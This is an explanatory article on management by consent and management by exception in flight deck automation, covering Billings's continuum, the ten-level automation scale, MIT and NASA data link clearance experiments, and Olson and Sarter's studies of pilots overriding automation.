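# Management by consent and management by exception in flight deck automation

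## Automation that asks first and automation that acts first

Management by consent and management by exception are two ways of dividing decisions between airline pilots and flight deck automation. Under management by consent, the automation proposes an action and carries it out only after the pilot approves. Under management by exception, the automation acts on its own unless the pilot stops or overrides it. In *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, a report for NASA, Billings (1991) described both as points on a continuum from flying by hand to systems that operate without any attention from the pilot.

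The two differ in their default outcome, meaning what happens if the pilot does nothing. For example, an airliner in cruise, with its planned descent already in the onboard computer, may reach the point where the descent should begin while both pilots are dealing with a call about a sick passenger. Under management by consent, the aircraft stays level until a pilot approves the descent, whereas under management by exception it starts descending unless a pilot intervenes. The computer, the route, the displays and the pilots' right to refuse the descent can be the same in both cases.

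In *To Intervene or not to Intervene* (1999), Dekker and Woods traced the phrase "management by exception" back more than a century to writers on industrial management. Frederick Taylor, writing in 1911, wanted an assistant to go through a manager's reports and mark the unusually good and unusually bad results, so that the manager could skip the rest. In the 1970s, engineers who studied human supervision of machines adopted the idea, with a computer in the assistant's role. The analogy is loose, because Taylor's manager read about exceptions in a report, whereas a pilot has to catch them while the aircraft is moving.

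### The equipment

An autopilot moves the aircraft's control surfaces to reach or hold a target that the pilot has set. Pilots set short-term targets on the mode control panel, a row of windows and knobs at the top of the instrument panel. Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, gives the example of flying a heading of 180 degrees. The pilot dials 180 into the heading window, but this has no effect until the pilot presses the heading knob, which selects the autopilot mode that uses the number.

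The flight management system is an onboard computer that stores the planned route, speeds and altitudes and directs the autopilot to follow them. Pilots enter data using a keypad and a small screen that shows about twelve lines. The system's instructions reach the autopilot only when the pilots have selected the right navigation modes on the mode control panel.

A mode display uses short text labels to show which modes are active. Pilots need it because the same entry can have very different effects in different modes. In January 1992, the crew of an Airbus A320 approaching Strasbourg, France, meant to set a descent path of about three degrees. In Olson's account, their entry instead set a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute because of the active mode, and the aircraft crashed several miles short of the runway.

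Much of what pilots enter comes from air traffic control. A clearance is a controller's instruction or permission to fly a given route, altitude or speed. Controllers have traditionally spoken clearances over the radio, but they can instead send them to the cockpit as text over a digital channel called data link. A computer can load a text clearance into the flight management system without any retyping, so designers have to decide whether the pilot must approve it first.

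### Billings's continuum

Billings ordered the levels by how directly the pilot takes part. At one end is direct manual control, in which the pilot flies by hand without help. No airliner of 1991 was flown entirely this way, but if an aircraft's certification allowed flying without the automation, pilots had to show that they could do it before they qualified on the type. Assisted manual control adds aids such as the flight director, a cue on the display that shows the pilot which way to steer. In shared control, the pilot and a computer jointly control the same movement. When an A320 pilot moves the sidestick, for example, the flight control computers reshape the input and keep the aircraft within set limits.

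Under management by delegation, the pilot moves from controlling to managing. This is how pilots ordinarily use an autopilot. They set a heading or an altitude, and the autopilot flies it unless it cannot.

Management by consent hands more over to the automation, because the automation already has the goals for later stages of the flight. It still needs the pilot's consent before it begins a new phase or carries out certain critical procedures. In Billings's example, the A320 does not leave its cruise altitude to begin a programmed descent until the pilot takes an enabling action. This was the first instance of management by consent in aircraft automation that Billings knew of.

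Under management by exception, the automation acts without first asking for the pilot's consent. A flight management system works this way when it follows its stored route from one waypoint to the next, for the whole flight if nobody changes the plan. Pilots have to change the plan fairly often, usually because a controller alters the route during the descent.

At the far end, autonomous operation follows instructions that the designers fixed in advance and needs no management from the pilot. The A320's bank and pitch limits work this way, and the MD-11's automatic system controllers mostly do too. An A320 pilot can exceed the limits only by switching off parts of the flight control computers or flying below the values at which the protection cuts out.

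The A320 thus appears at three levels, and Billings noted that pilots often mix levels, for instance by setting thrust by hand while the autopilot steers. Consent and exception describe single functions, so applying either label to a whole aircraft is not very informative.

The descent example also shows that an approval step can be unobtrusive. On the flight decks that Olson describes, an autopilot descending in vertical navigation mode is limited by the higher of the flight management system's altitude restriction and the altitude set in the mode control panel's window. The aircraft therefore stays at cruise if the pilot leaves the cruise altitude in that window, and dialling in a lower altitude serves much the same purpose as the A320's enabling action. Waiting for consent can also cause problems, because an aircraft that stays level past its planned descent point is soon too high for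 its arrival, and the crew then has to descend more steeply or fly further.

### Approval and veto on the ten-level scale

More than a decade before Billings, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) had drawn finer distinctions in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, which is about remotely controlled undersea vehicles with manipulators and sensors. Their scale of automation has ten levels. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, gives the scale in a simplified wording that Sheridan published in 1992. The levels are listed below, each with its default outcome and the nearest of Billings's modes.

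| Level | What the computer does | If the pilot does nothing | Nearest mode in Billings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Gives no help | No action | Direct manual control |
| 2–4 | Offers all the options, a few, or one | No action | Assisted manual control |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the pilot approves | No action | Management by consent |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | Action starts when the time runs out | Management by exception |
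| 7 | Acts, then always informs the pilot | Action goes ahead | Management by exception |
| 8–9 | Acts, and informs the pilot only on request or when its own rules call for it | Action goes ahead | Between exception and autonomous operation |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the pilot | Action goes ahead | Autonomous operation |

The match is rough. Shared control has no row because the scale covers decisions that either the human or the computer makes, not movements that both shape at once. But the scale separates two forms of management by exception, which Billings puts under a single heading.

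Level 6 gives the pilot a veto window, a period between the announcement of an automatic action and its start. For example, the display might show a message that the descent will begin in thirty seconds, with a button to cancel it. A pilot who cancels in time has nothing to undo. At level 7 the notice comes after the action, so the pilot can only interrupt what is already under way or reverse what is already done. Inagaki mentions one means of interruption, the "supervisory override" on some aircraft, which lets the pilot add force on the controls when the autopilot's manoeuvre is unsatisfactory. Interrupting an action is generally harder than vetoing it, because by the time the pilot steps in, the aircraft has already turned, climbed or slowed, and switching off the automation does not reverse the change. A veto window, however, must be long enough for the pilot to respond. Ten seconds may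 be plenty for a pilot who is already watching but too short for one who first has to find the right page on a screen.

A single number for the level of automation can also be misleading about how much the pilot controls. Inagaki follows Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens in separating four functions (gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out), each with its own level of automation. A pilot may keep full control of the action while a computer controls what information the pilot receives. For example, if an engine catches fire late in the takeoff run, the fire bell may stay silent until the aircraft reaches, say, 400 feet, or until about 25 seconds have passed. There are good reasons to spare the crew this distraction, but any decision they make in the interval is based on information that the designers have filtered.

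The scale is more useful for sorting designs than as a guide to behaviour. Dekker and Woods objected that it leaves open how a supervisor should decide when to step in and when to back off. In a later exchange, Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agreed that models of this kind may not describe what operators do in complex systems.

### The case for consent

Billings's argument for consent starts from the pilot's responsibility. US regulations give the pilot in command essentially unlimited authority so that he or she can answer for the safety of the flight. To command an operation, the pilot must take part in it and therefore needs information about it. The pilot must also be able to monitor the automation, which is possible only if it normally behaves predictably, and is of little use unless the pilot knows what the automation is about to do.

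Management by exception makes it harder for pilots to stay involved. A modern aircraft can fly for long periods with hardly any action from its crew, and even capable, motivated pilots get tired or start thinking about problems at home. Management by consent requires the pilot's approval at each new phase, which keeps the pilot involved and aware of what the system is about to do, and gives the pilot a chance to object before it acts. Billings thought consent might matter more as decision-making aids arrived in the cockpit, because crews could use the approval step to monitor a system that had not yet proved trustworthy.

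The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reasoned similarly in a 2003 design standard. The *Automation* chapter requires designers to give users an active role through meaningful tasks, whatever the level of automation, on the grounds that people cannot stay aware of a system passively.

Billings attached the condition that consent must be informed, and human factors researchers did not yet know how to keep it from becoming perfunctory. A pilot who has approved hundreds of correct proposals has little reason to read the next one closely. Billings also warned that pilots resent tasks that exist only to prove they are still present, and find ways around them, so an approval step must be relevant to the flight and pilots must see that it is.

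Careful reading may not be enough either. According to Olson, Charles Layton, Phillip Smith and Elaine McCoy found that pilots using a computer aid for flight planning often followed risky suggestions when the aid had left out the projected track of hazardous weather. The pilots were free to refuse any suggestion, but they had trouble judging the aid's reasoning because it was too complex for them to check.

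An approval step can also cause too much delay. In 1995, the crew of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, responded to a terrain warning with maximum thrust, but the speed brakes, panels that slow the aircraft, were still out from the descent, and the aircraft hit a mountain. Inagaki argues that retracting the brakes automatically could have prevented the crash, and finds it hard to imagine a pilot wanting maximum thrust and speed brakes together. When the right action is this clear and time is this short, asking for approval adds little but delay. Billings's case is strongest for actions like the A320's descent, where the pilot has time to think and may have information that the computer lacks.

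The yaw damper is a borderline case. It moves the rudder automatically to suppress yaw, the side-to-side swing of an aircraft's nose. Billings wrote in passing that the consent principle, taken to its logical conclusion, covers even the yaw damper of an older aircraft, since the pilots can switch it off. But the same report lists yaw dampers among the aids that normally run full-time and autonomously.

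Both descriptions can be right, depending on what counts as the action. By leaving the damper on, pilots consent, in a sense, to damping as a whole, but they don't approve individual rudder movements. If such standing permission were enough for management by consent, nothing would be left in the category of management by exception, because pilots also load the route, engage the autopilot and can disengage it. A firmer test is what happens when the pilot does nothing. Each rudder movement still goes ahead, which places the damper at management by exception or a higher level of automation. The off switch lets pilots override the damper, and Billings expected that some future aircraft might not offer even that.

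### Having the authority to stop an action and being able to stop it

An off switch gives a pilot formal authority, meaning the right and a working control to refuse or stop an automated action. Preventive ability is the chance that the pilot will in practice stop a wrong action before it does harm. Billings describes a device that gave pilots formal authority but limited their preventive ability. Piper, a maker of light aircraft, gave its Arrow series a mechanism that lowered the landing gear when it sensed low power and low airspeed. The mechanism worked effectively, and a bypass switch let the pilot stop it from lowering the gear. But a pilot who was flying slowly on purpose, at altitude, had to keep pressure on the switch while the flight controls and the power lever needed both hands.

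Olson distinguishes three limits on a pilot's authority. The design may make override physically impossible, the pilot may be unable to assess the automation's reasoning, or reprogramming may be too much trouble. The third seems to be the most common. When Olson and Nadine Sarter studied pilots of highly automated aircraft, more than 75 percent of the reported problems with overriding automation involved reprogramming it, and far fewer involved taking manual control.

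The pilot has to look in the right place before any control is useful. According to Olson, pilots of these aircraft tend to check the indications they expect to change, so they miss changes they do not expect. Some flight management systems delete every altitude restriction in the stored descent when the crew selects a different runway. The designers assumed that a new runway would need a new descent profile, which is often wrong when the two runways are parallel. Pilots often fail to check whether the restrictions are still there.

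In a 1999 simulator study that Olson reports, nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened the page containing evidence of an error still failed to detect it, because the page was cluttered with similar-looking numbers.

The pilot then has to understand what the automation is doing. Earlier on the flight to Cali, the crew had entered the letter R for a radio beacon named Rozo. The computer matched the letter to a different beacon, near Bogotá, and turned the aircraft away from its destination. The crew took almost a minute to realise how far off course they were heading. *Human-Centered Aviation Automation* (Billings, 1996), a follow-up to the 1991 report, related many incidents and a few serious accidents to automation's complexity, autonomy, opacity and coupling (the links through which one component affects others).

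Supervisors must also decide in time. Dekker and Woods note that gathering evidence for longer improves a supervisor's judgment but leaves less time to act on it. They also distinguish an anomaly, which is a departure from what the supervisor expects of the process, from an exception, which is a judgment that whoever is handling the anomaly is not coping. A pilot who sees the speed drop may be right to wait, since the automation may already be correcting it. But Dekker and Woods also cite a 1976 report on newly automated steel plants, where supervisors were unsure how their own intervention would interfere with the automatic correction and frequently let anomalies escalate. The FAA's standard recommends that users keep a means of override unless they would not have enough time to decide.

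Finally, pilots need an effective control. A China Airlines Boeing 747 lost power on one engine at high altitude off San Francisco. As the aircraft slowed, the autopilot applied more and more control force to keep the wings level, but the displays gave the crew little sign of how much. When the crew disconnected the autopilot, the switch worked, but they were not ready for the inputs they suddenly had to make, and the aircraft lost 30,000 feet before they recovered it.

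A pilot must succeed at all of these steps to stop a wrong action, so the chances multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that a pilot succeeds nine times in ten at each of the five: looking, noticing, understanding, deciding in time and using a control that works. The chance of succeeding at all five is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. Even with full formal authority, the pilot would fail to stop about four wrong actions in ten. Under management by exception, the automation carries out the action after any of these failures. Under management by consent, it does not act if the pilot never looks at the proposal, but it does if the pilot approves the proposal without reading it.

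## Checking clearances sent by data link: the MIT experiments

When a controller changes an airliner's route by radio, a pilot hears the new clearance, writes it down, reads it back and types it into the flight management system. Each step gives the pilot another chance to notice a mistake in the clearance. Data link can remove most of these steps. With automatic loading, which early papers call gating, the pilot only has to approve the clearance.

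The systems that engineers proposed around 1990 all still required the pilot's approval. *An Experimental Study of the Effects of Automation on Pilot Situational Awareness* (Hahn and Hansman, 1992) described a concern that pilots would supervise the exchange of clearances instead of taking part in it, and so might not be fully aware of what they were accepting. This is the perfunctory consent that Billings feared. Two studies at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) tested for it by sending pilots bad clearances and counting how many they approved.

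### The first experiment

In *An Evaluation of Automation for Flight Path Management in Transport Category Aircraft*, Chandra (1989) had six Boeing 757 and 767 pilots fly nine simulated scenarios around Denver. They flew three scenarios with each of three ways of delivering clearances. The pilots did not know that some clearances would be unacceptable, such as those that led through a thunderstorm or sent the aircraft to Colorado Springs instead of Denver. They received 60 unacceptable clearances in total.

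| Delivery | What the pilot received | Reply to the controller | Entry into the computer | Bad clearances missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verbal | Spoken message | Spoken readback | Typed | 1 of 19 |
| Text | Message on a screen | Key press | Typed | 3 of 20 |
| Graphical | Message on a screen, with the new route drawn on the map | Key press | Automatic | 4 of 21 |

Graphical delivery was by far the fastest, and pilots rated its workload lowest. But they missed 19 percent of the bad clearances delivered graphically, compared with 5 percent of those delivered verbally. Chandra concluded that pilots were about equally aware of their situation in all three modes, while Hahn and Hansman later read the same counts as a possible sign that automation and the missing readback did harm. The counts are too small to show which interpretation is right. Verbal and graphical delivery had only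 five misses between them, and if the two were equally good, verbal delivery would have one or none of those misses by chance about one time in five.

The main problem is that the graphical method differed from the verbal one in display, reply and loading at once, which a larger sample would not have fixed. Automatic loading might have made pilots less careful while the map made errors easier to see, and the two effects would have partly cancelled out. There are hints of both. Pilots rejected 7 of the 21 bad graphical clearances without first accepting them, compared with 4 of the 19 verbal ones. But Chandra also noticed that some pilots always checked their charts before accepting a graphical clearance and others never did.

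### Separating loading from display

Hahn and Hansman independently varied delivery (verbal, text or graphical), entry (manual or automatic) and readback (required or not). To save time, they tried manual entry without readback only with verbal delivery, which left ten of the twelve possible combinations. Their subjects were nine volunteers from one airline, all qualified on the Boeing 757 and 767, with an average of more than 13,000 flying hours. Each flew ten scenarios, one for each combination.

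With automatic loading, the pilot could approve and execute a new route with two keystrokes. With graphical delivery, the new route flashed green and orange on the map, and new altitudes and speeds appeared on the altimeter and airspeed indicator. This time, no text accompanied the graphics.

Every scenario began in the descent, about 120 nautical miles from the destination, and lasted about twenty minutes. The pilot received five clearances, of which three were acceptable, one led into bad weather, and one contained a routing error. Some of the faulty routings used an approach fix (a point where an approach begins) for a different runway. Others used a runway that existed at a nearby airport but not at the destination. A third group sent the aircraft back the way it had come, but the experimenters dropped these 28 cases from the analysis of routing errors because controllers often give odd-looking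 routes to keep aircraft apart. One pilot said that crews flying into New York "expect anything".

The experimenters measured situation awareness by whether pilots detected these errors. Situation awareness is a pilot's knowledge of the aircraft's present state and surroundings and of what will happen next. The experimenters recorded whether the pilot rejected the clearance on first reviewing it, rejected it later, or never noticed the error.

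### One bad clearance, step by step

In one scenario the pilot is descending towards Baltimore-Washington International Airport and expects an instrument approach to runway 33 Left, in which a radio beam guides the aircraft to the runway. The controller then sends a new clearance to fly direct to a point named BALTO, descend to 3,000 feet, hold that altitude until the aircraft is on the beam for runway 33 Left, and fly the approach.

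BALTO is a real point, and the airport is using runway 33 Left. But BALTO lies on the approach to runway 28, which the airport is also using. Each item in the clearance is therefore plausible, and only the combination is wrong. An aircraft that flies to BALTO is out of position for the approach to 33 Left, and its route has a gap between BALTO and that approach.

A pilot who enters the clearance by hand can read it back and type BALTO correctly without checking the chart for runway 33 Left. With automatic loading, BALTO is already in the proposed route, and the pilot can approve it without checking the chart either. To catch the error, the pilot has to look at the approach chart or see on the map that BALTO is not in line with the runway.

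If the pilot objected, the controller sent a corrected clearance after about ten seconds. If not, the controller sent it when the aircraft reached a set position. This automatic correction kept the scenarios on schedule but limited the time pilots had to notice the error, so the detection rates may be somewhat too low.

All of these errors were goal conflicts, in which a clearance does not fit the aircraft's state, the rules or the pilot's aims. The experiment did not test implementation conflicts, in which the clearance is acceptable but the automation carries it out in a way the pilot does not expect. Olson and Sarter's later simulator experiment covered both.

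### What the pilots caught

Pilots caught 96 percent of the 83 clearances into bad weather but only 55 percent of the 52 routing errors, a statistically significant difference. Hahn and Hansman pointed out that a thunderstorm on the route is always unwelcome, whereas route changes are a normal part of flying and controllers often have reasons for them that a crew cannot see. A pilot who receives a strange route may therefore reasonably assume that the controller knows best. The weather was also visible to pilots, because the simulator showed radar returns and the programmed route on the same map.

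Pilots noticed weather errors much sooner with graphical delivery, rejecting every clearance into weather on first seeing it. They initially rejected 52 percent with text and 56 percent with verbal delivery, and caught most of the rest later. For weather and routing errors together, pilots eventually caught 91 percent with graphical delivery, 78 percent with text and 76 percent with verbal delivery, but the sample was too small to confirm this difference. For routing errors alone, graphical delivery was significantly better than verbal delivery but not significantly better than text.

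Contrary to the original worry, pilots caught more routing errors when the clearance loaded automatically (64 percent) than when they typed it in (42 percent). The method of entry made no detectable difference for weather errors, because pilots caught nearly all of them with either method.

The sample was too small to confirm the gap of 22 percentage points. Four of the ten combinations used manual entry, so they would have included roughly 20 of the 52 routing errors, and catching four or five more of those would have closed the gap. The comparison is also slightly uneven, because half of the manual combinations used verbal delivery, against a third of the automatic ones. Pilots did worse on routing errors with verbal delivery than with graphical, so some of the apparent benefit of automatic loading may have come from the display.

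Readback had no consistent effect. It seemed to help pilots find routing errors when loading was automatic and to hinder them when they typed, but again there were too few cases to be sure.

Pilots had to approve the new route in every condition. If the pilot did nothing, the aircraft kept to its old route, even when the new one was already in the computer. The experiment therefore compares two kinds of management by consent, one in which the pilot enters the clearance before approving it and one in which the computer enters it. It does not show how many bad clearances pilots would have stopped under management by exception.

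### Does typing help a pilot think?

Hahn and Hansman had started from the idea that a pilot's awareness depends on how many times he or she reviews the clearance. Receiving a clearance, reading it back and typing it in makes three reviews, whereas approving an automatically loaded clearance without readback involves only one, so the traditional procedure should have produced the greatest awareness.

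During the experiment, the experimenters came to believe that the kind of review mattered more than the number of reviews. Typing took the pilots much longer and directed their attention to the spelling of waypoints and the digits of altitudes, which left less attention for whether the route made sense. Several pilots likewise said that automatic loading gave them more time to evaluate the clearance. A readback may then be useful as a prompt for a second look, and the experimenters suggested that the two pilots could do it between themselves, without the controller.

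The account is plausible, but the experiment's design biased the comparison in its favour. The simulator's flight management system used an ordinary computer keyboard with a different layout from the one these pilots knew, which probably made typing more distracting than it is in the aircraft. A researcher acted as the second pilot. In a real crew, one pilot can type while the other considers the route, and two pilots might divide the checking differently. The subjects were volunteers, who may have liked new technology more than the average airline pilot does.

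The experiment also reveals little about whether pilots become complacent about checking automatically loaded clearances after months in which nearly all of them were fine. Two of every five clearances in the experiment were bad, and a pilot could have received eighteen bad ones by the last scenario. Errors that frequent give pilots a reason to keep checking. Airline pilots surveyed by Chandra said they rejected only 5 to 10 percent of clearances in ordinary flying.

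### Later simulations

At least one later study suggests the opposite. As summarized in *An Investigation of Flight Deck Data Link in the Terminal Area* (Martin, Dulchinos and colleagues, 2013), *An examination of data link autoload and message length* (Logsdon, 1996) found that crews may be less likely to notice wrong elements in a clearance when they load it automatically than when they enter it by hand. Because the earlier trend is unconfirmed and this finding is tentative, the effect of automatic loading on error detection remains an open question.

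Martin and colleagues ran their own study at NASA, in which ten airline crews flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator into San Francisco. The crews flew each of three routes twice, once with automatic loading available for some clearances and once without. Captains reported higher workload when they had to load clearances manually, except on the oceanic route, where they had more time between messages. All the pilots wanted automatic loading.

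To the researchers' surprise, crews took longer to answer loadable messages than other data link messages. They may have been checking the loaded entries with extra care. But many clearances were only partly loadable, so the crews may instead have spent the extra time working out which parts the computer would enter. The results do not show which explanation is right. The researchers counted misunderstandings, such as a pilot saying 250 knots when the clearance was for 260, but did not measure how many unacceptable clearances the crews approved.

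*Human factors investigation of manual and loadable data comm messages in NextGen* (Letsu-Dake, Ball and Pepitone, 2013), a Honeywell study for the FAA, found no significant difference in response time between manual and loadable clearances. The five Boeing 777 crews used the load function 74 percent of the time when it was available. One recommendation was to make it more obvious that a message can be loaded.

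### Loadable clearances in service

Incident reports from regular flights show problems that the MIT experiments did not include. Cardosi and Lennertz (2022), in *Flightcrew Human Factors in Message Complexity and Clearance Negotiation*, reviewed more than 4,000 official reports of pilot deviations and 85 reports that pilots submitted. The reports can show how errors happen but not how often, because nobody knows how many similar clearances crews handled correctly. The official reports probably also undercount loading errors.

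Automatic loading prevents some mistakes. In one case a crew had clearance to a point at 38 degrees north, but the aircraft was heading for 38 degrees 30 minutes, the kind of error that manual entry makes more likely. But automatic loading also creates a new task, because the computer may load only part of a clearance, and the pilot must then find and enter the rest. In a 2001 survey that Cardosi and Lennertz cite, 36 percent of the 90 pilots who had received loadable messages found it moderately difficult or difficult to predict which part would load. Twenty-two percent had overlooked the prompt to load a message at least once.

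The FAA issued a safety alert about partial loading in 2023. AIN's *Pilot Errors Prompt FAA Alert on CPDLC Procedures* (2023) reported that some route changes require crews to enter the departure procedure by hand every time a revision arrives. Some pilots had also misread a message clearing them to a waypoint along a specified route as permission to fly straight there. An incomplete load is an implementation conflict. The pilot can judge the clearance correctly and still approve a route that differs from it.

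Many other errors came from pilots who read what they expected to read. A crew at 32,000 feet asked to climb to 34,000. The controller approved 33,000, the crew replied that they would comply, and moments later the aircraft was passing 33,700 feet. Other crews did not notice that a revised route differed from the one already in the computer. One pilot explained, "I assumed it was via our original route clearance". Controllers occasionally send revisions that change nothing, which makes this assumption easier to make. *CPDLC Domestic Operational Issues*, an alert issued by NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System in October 2023, describes a similar case in which a crew misread the altitude in a departure clearance and flew to the wrong one.

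A pilot who reads back a radio clearance incorrectly gives the controller a chance to correct the error. A data link reply contains only the agreement to comply, so the controller cannot tell what the crew thinks they have agreed to. Reading the message aloud within the cockpit can also cause errors, because a pilot who hears a colleague misread it may then see the same wrong words on the screen. In many of the reports that Cardosi and Lennertz reviewed, one pilot had misread the clearance to the other. The International Civil Aviation Organization therefore recommends that both pilots read each message silently and discuss it before they reply or act.

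More recently, some crews over the North Atlantic have approved a new route and then failed to fly it. In December 2024, the oceanic control centre at Gander, Canada, began sending changes to oceanic routes by data link. Shieff (2026), in *NAT CPDLC Route Uplinks*, describes a typical sequence. The crew receives a new route and replies that they will comply. About five minutes later, the controller asks them to confirm their assigned route. If they answer before loading the new route, the aircraft's system transmits the old one, and the mismatch triggers an alert at the control centre.

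Accepting the clearance does not change the aircraft's route, so a crew that accepts it and then gets distracted will by default continue on the old route. Gander went back to voice in May 2025 for changes issued before aircraft enter oceanic airspace, and the FAA published a notice about the problem in January 2026. At that time Gander still intended to resume sending these changes by data link. The North Atlantic's monitoring agency counted 475 lateral errors (errors in an aircraft's horizontal route) in 2025, which Shieff reports as a 71 percent rise. That total includes errors of every cause, and Gander used voice for some of the changes for much of the year, so it would be wrong to blame data link for the whole increase.

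Ground systems can catch a crew's failure to load a cleared route by automatically comparing the aircraft's route with its clearance. In 2020, according to a North Atlantic safety report summarised by Cardosi and Lennertz, 24 events involved crews who flew, or were about to fly, their original flight plan instead of their clearance. In 19 of them, controllers intervened before the aircraft left its cleared route, after an automatic alert or a route confirmation had revealed the error. But the comparison cannot detect a mistake in the clearance itself. If a controller mistakenly clears an aircraft to BALTO and the crew loads BALTO, the two routes match, and the pilots must still notice that the point belongs to another runway.

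## Pilots' preference for consent and how well they used it

In the late 1990s, Wesley Olson and Nadine Sarter surveyed 206 airline pilots about management by consent, management by exception and full automation. The pilots ranked five designs of a future system in scenarios that involved data link and free flight, a proposal to let crews choose their own routes and altitudes. They strongly preferred management by consent, in which the automation needs the pilot's approval before it acts, and most often cited control as the reason.

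Olson and Sarter then tested Boeing 757 pilots in a simulator where the automation needed their approval. The pilots often approved actions that they should have refused.

### What pilots wanted, and when

A pilot in command is legally and morally responsible for the flight, so it is natural to want to make the final decision. Olson calls the alternative a double bind, in which an operator is responsible for a system but lacks the authority to take every action it needs. Research in several fields has linked this split between responsibility and authority to poor performance. Outside the airlines, *Teammates Instead of Tools*, a study of people who worked with drones, found that stress was slightly higher when participants could only veto the automation's choices than when they confirmed them first.

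However, high time pressure, high workload and low task criticality shifted the airline pilots' preference toward management by exception. If a task matters little, a wrong action does little harm, so answering a request for approval may not be worth the effort. Under time pressure or high workload, the pilot may have no attention to spare for the request.

Requests for approval would also tend to come when pilots are already busy. Olson reports that cockpit automation has redistributed pilots' work more than it has reduced it. Pilots have less work in cruise, which was already quiet, and more during departure and arrival, when controllers often change routes and altitudes and the crew has to enter each change.

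A pilot who is too busy to judge a proposal is probably also too busy to catch a wrong action once it has started. Management by exception spares the pilot from having to answer, which may be reason enough to use it for an unimportant task. For an important task in a busy descent, it saves a few seconds but gives up the control that these pilots said they valued.

The survey recorded opinions of designs that did not exist yet, and people can misjudge how they would use a system. It also gave some reason to doubt that consent would work well. A pilot who approves an action relies on a prediction of what the automation will do, and most of these pilots had known such a prediction to fail, since 78.2 percent said that automation had surprised them. A single surprise in a career was enough to be counted, so the figure does not measure how common surprises are.

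Many of the pilots also said overriding automation was too easy, too difficult or both. An override is too easy if a pilot can trigger it by accident, for instance by leaning on the control column, and too difficult if it takes a dozen keystrokes while the aircraft is already turning.

Most of the reported override problems involved reprogramming the automation, and pilots cannot always avoid reprogramming by taking manual control. Olson gives the example of a Category III approach, which crews fly in very poor visibility. It demands more precision than a pilot can achieve by hand, so the crew has to correct the automation by reprogramming it.

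### Two judgments in one approval

The survey also showed that pilots and automation conflict over both goals and implementation. In *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems*, Olson and Sarter (1999) set out to study the two kinds of conflict separately. A goal conflict lies in the clearance itself, while an implementation conflict lies in how the automation carries out the clearance. The table shows the types they distinguished, with an example of each, some from outside their work.

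| Conflict | What does not fit | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inappropriate goal | The clearance and a regulation or other constraint on the flight | A clearance to a point that belongs to another runway's approach |
| Impossible goal | The clearance and the aircraft's present state | A clearance to "descend" to an altitude above the aircraft |
| Implementation: less than expected | The pilot expects a step that the automation leaves out | The computer loads only part of a clearance |
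| Implementation: more than expected | The automation adds a step that the pilot does not expect | A change of runway also deletes altitude restrictions |
| Implementation: an unexpected manner | The automation does the task, but in a way the pilot did not foresee or want | The aircraft overshoots the approach beam and turns back to it from the other side |

A pilot who approves a clearance makes two judgments. The first is whether the clearance is acceptable, which the pilot can check against the message, the charts and the instruments. The second is whether the automation will carry it out as intended. The pilot must predict this, and the information needed may be somewhere inside the flight management system.

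### The simulator experiment

The experiment was the basis of Olson's doctoral dissertation, *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems* (1999), which Sarter supervised. The journal version is Olson and Sarter (2001), *Management by consent in human-machine systems*. Thirty Boeing 757 pilots each flew eight descents while responding to clearances from air traffic control. Each descent contained a different conflict, so a complete data set would have covered 240 conflicts.

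The researchers varied time pressure, whether the data link display used text or graphics, and whether clearances loaded automatically. They also recorded what the pilots said as they worked, which gave them evidence of what the pilots expected as well as what they did.

Pilots often failed to detect the conflicts, especially under time pressure, and so did not refuse the proposed action or intervene. They did particularly poorly on implementation conflicts and were most likely to miss a conflict when the automation did more than they expected.

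These pilots had formal authority over every proposal. Their preventive ability was lower because they did not know that there was anything to prevent.

The experiment may even have overstated the pilots' vigilance, because every descent contained a conflict, which gave them a reason to keep checking, as the frequent errors did at MIT.

### A change to a parallel runway

A pilot can judge a clearance correctly and still approve something harmful. On the Boeing 757 and many other Boeing aircraft, for example, a change of runway deletes altitude restrictions.

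Suppose a 757 is descending to land on runway 27 Left, and the crew is cleared to cross a certain point at or above 10,000 feet. That restriction is in the flight management system. The altitude window on the mode control panel is set to 4,000 feet, for later in the descent. The higher limit applies, so the autopilot will keep the aircraft at or above 10,000 feet until it passes the point.

The controller now changes the landing runway to 27 Right, which is parallel to the original one. The crew checks the clearance and finds nothing wrong. They select the new runway, and the map shows almost the same route as before, shifted slightly to one side.

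The computer has also deleted the 10,000-foot restriction. The only remaining limit is the 4,000 feet in the window, so the autopilot may take the aircraft below 10,000 feet before it reaches the point. The controller, who changed only the runway, still expects the crew to comply with the restriction and may have put another aircraft underneath.

Deleting the old altitudes makes sense when the new runway means landing in the opposite direction, but the computer cannot distinguish this from other runway changes. A human colleague who was unsure could ask whether to keep the altitudes, but the computer has no way to do so.

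The pilots in this example consent to the new runway, but nobody asks them about deleting the altitude restrictions. They can prevent the deletion only by refusing the runway, which they have no other reason to do. Once they approve it, the restrictions stay deleted unless the pilots notice the loss and enter them again, so this part of the change works much as it would under management by exception, but without a period in which to veto it.

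The evidence appears only on a page of the flight management system. Olson compares the system to a keyhole because it holds a great deal of data but shows very little at a time. To find the evidence, the pilot has to realise that the restrictions might have changed and remember which page lists them. Even on the right page, some pilots in the experiment missed the evidence of an error among similar-looking numbers.

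More recently, a user of a Collins flight deck described a similar problem on OPSGROUP, a trade site for flight operations. When a new route loads by data link before departure, the system removes the departure procedure and the cruise altitude, and with them the performance data, takeoff speeds, departure runway and winds. Without a checklist covering each item, the only remedy is to set up the whole flight again. The user would prefer to type in the one changed waypoint. This is a clear case of automation doing more than the pilot asked, though a single complaint doesn't show how common the problem is.

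### Why pilots miss the extra action

Pilots can detect a problem by looking for something they expect, or when a display draws their attention to something they were not looking for. Olson and Sarter attribute their results to failures in both. Pilots had trouble predicting what the automation would do, and the automation gave them poor feedback on what it was doing.

Pilots mainly check the indications they expect to change, which is efficient because there are far too many to read in the time available. This also works reasonably well when the automation does too little. A pilot who expects a new altitude in the window looks there, sees the old one and knows that something is wrong.

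The same method fails when the automation does too much. After the runway change, the pilot checks that the new runway is in the computer and that the route on the map leads to it. Both checks succeed, but neither prompts the pilot to look at the altitude restrictions, and doing them more carefully would not help. The pilot needs to know about the deletion already or have it pointed out.

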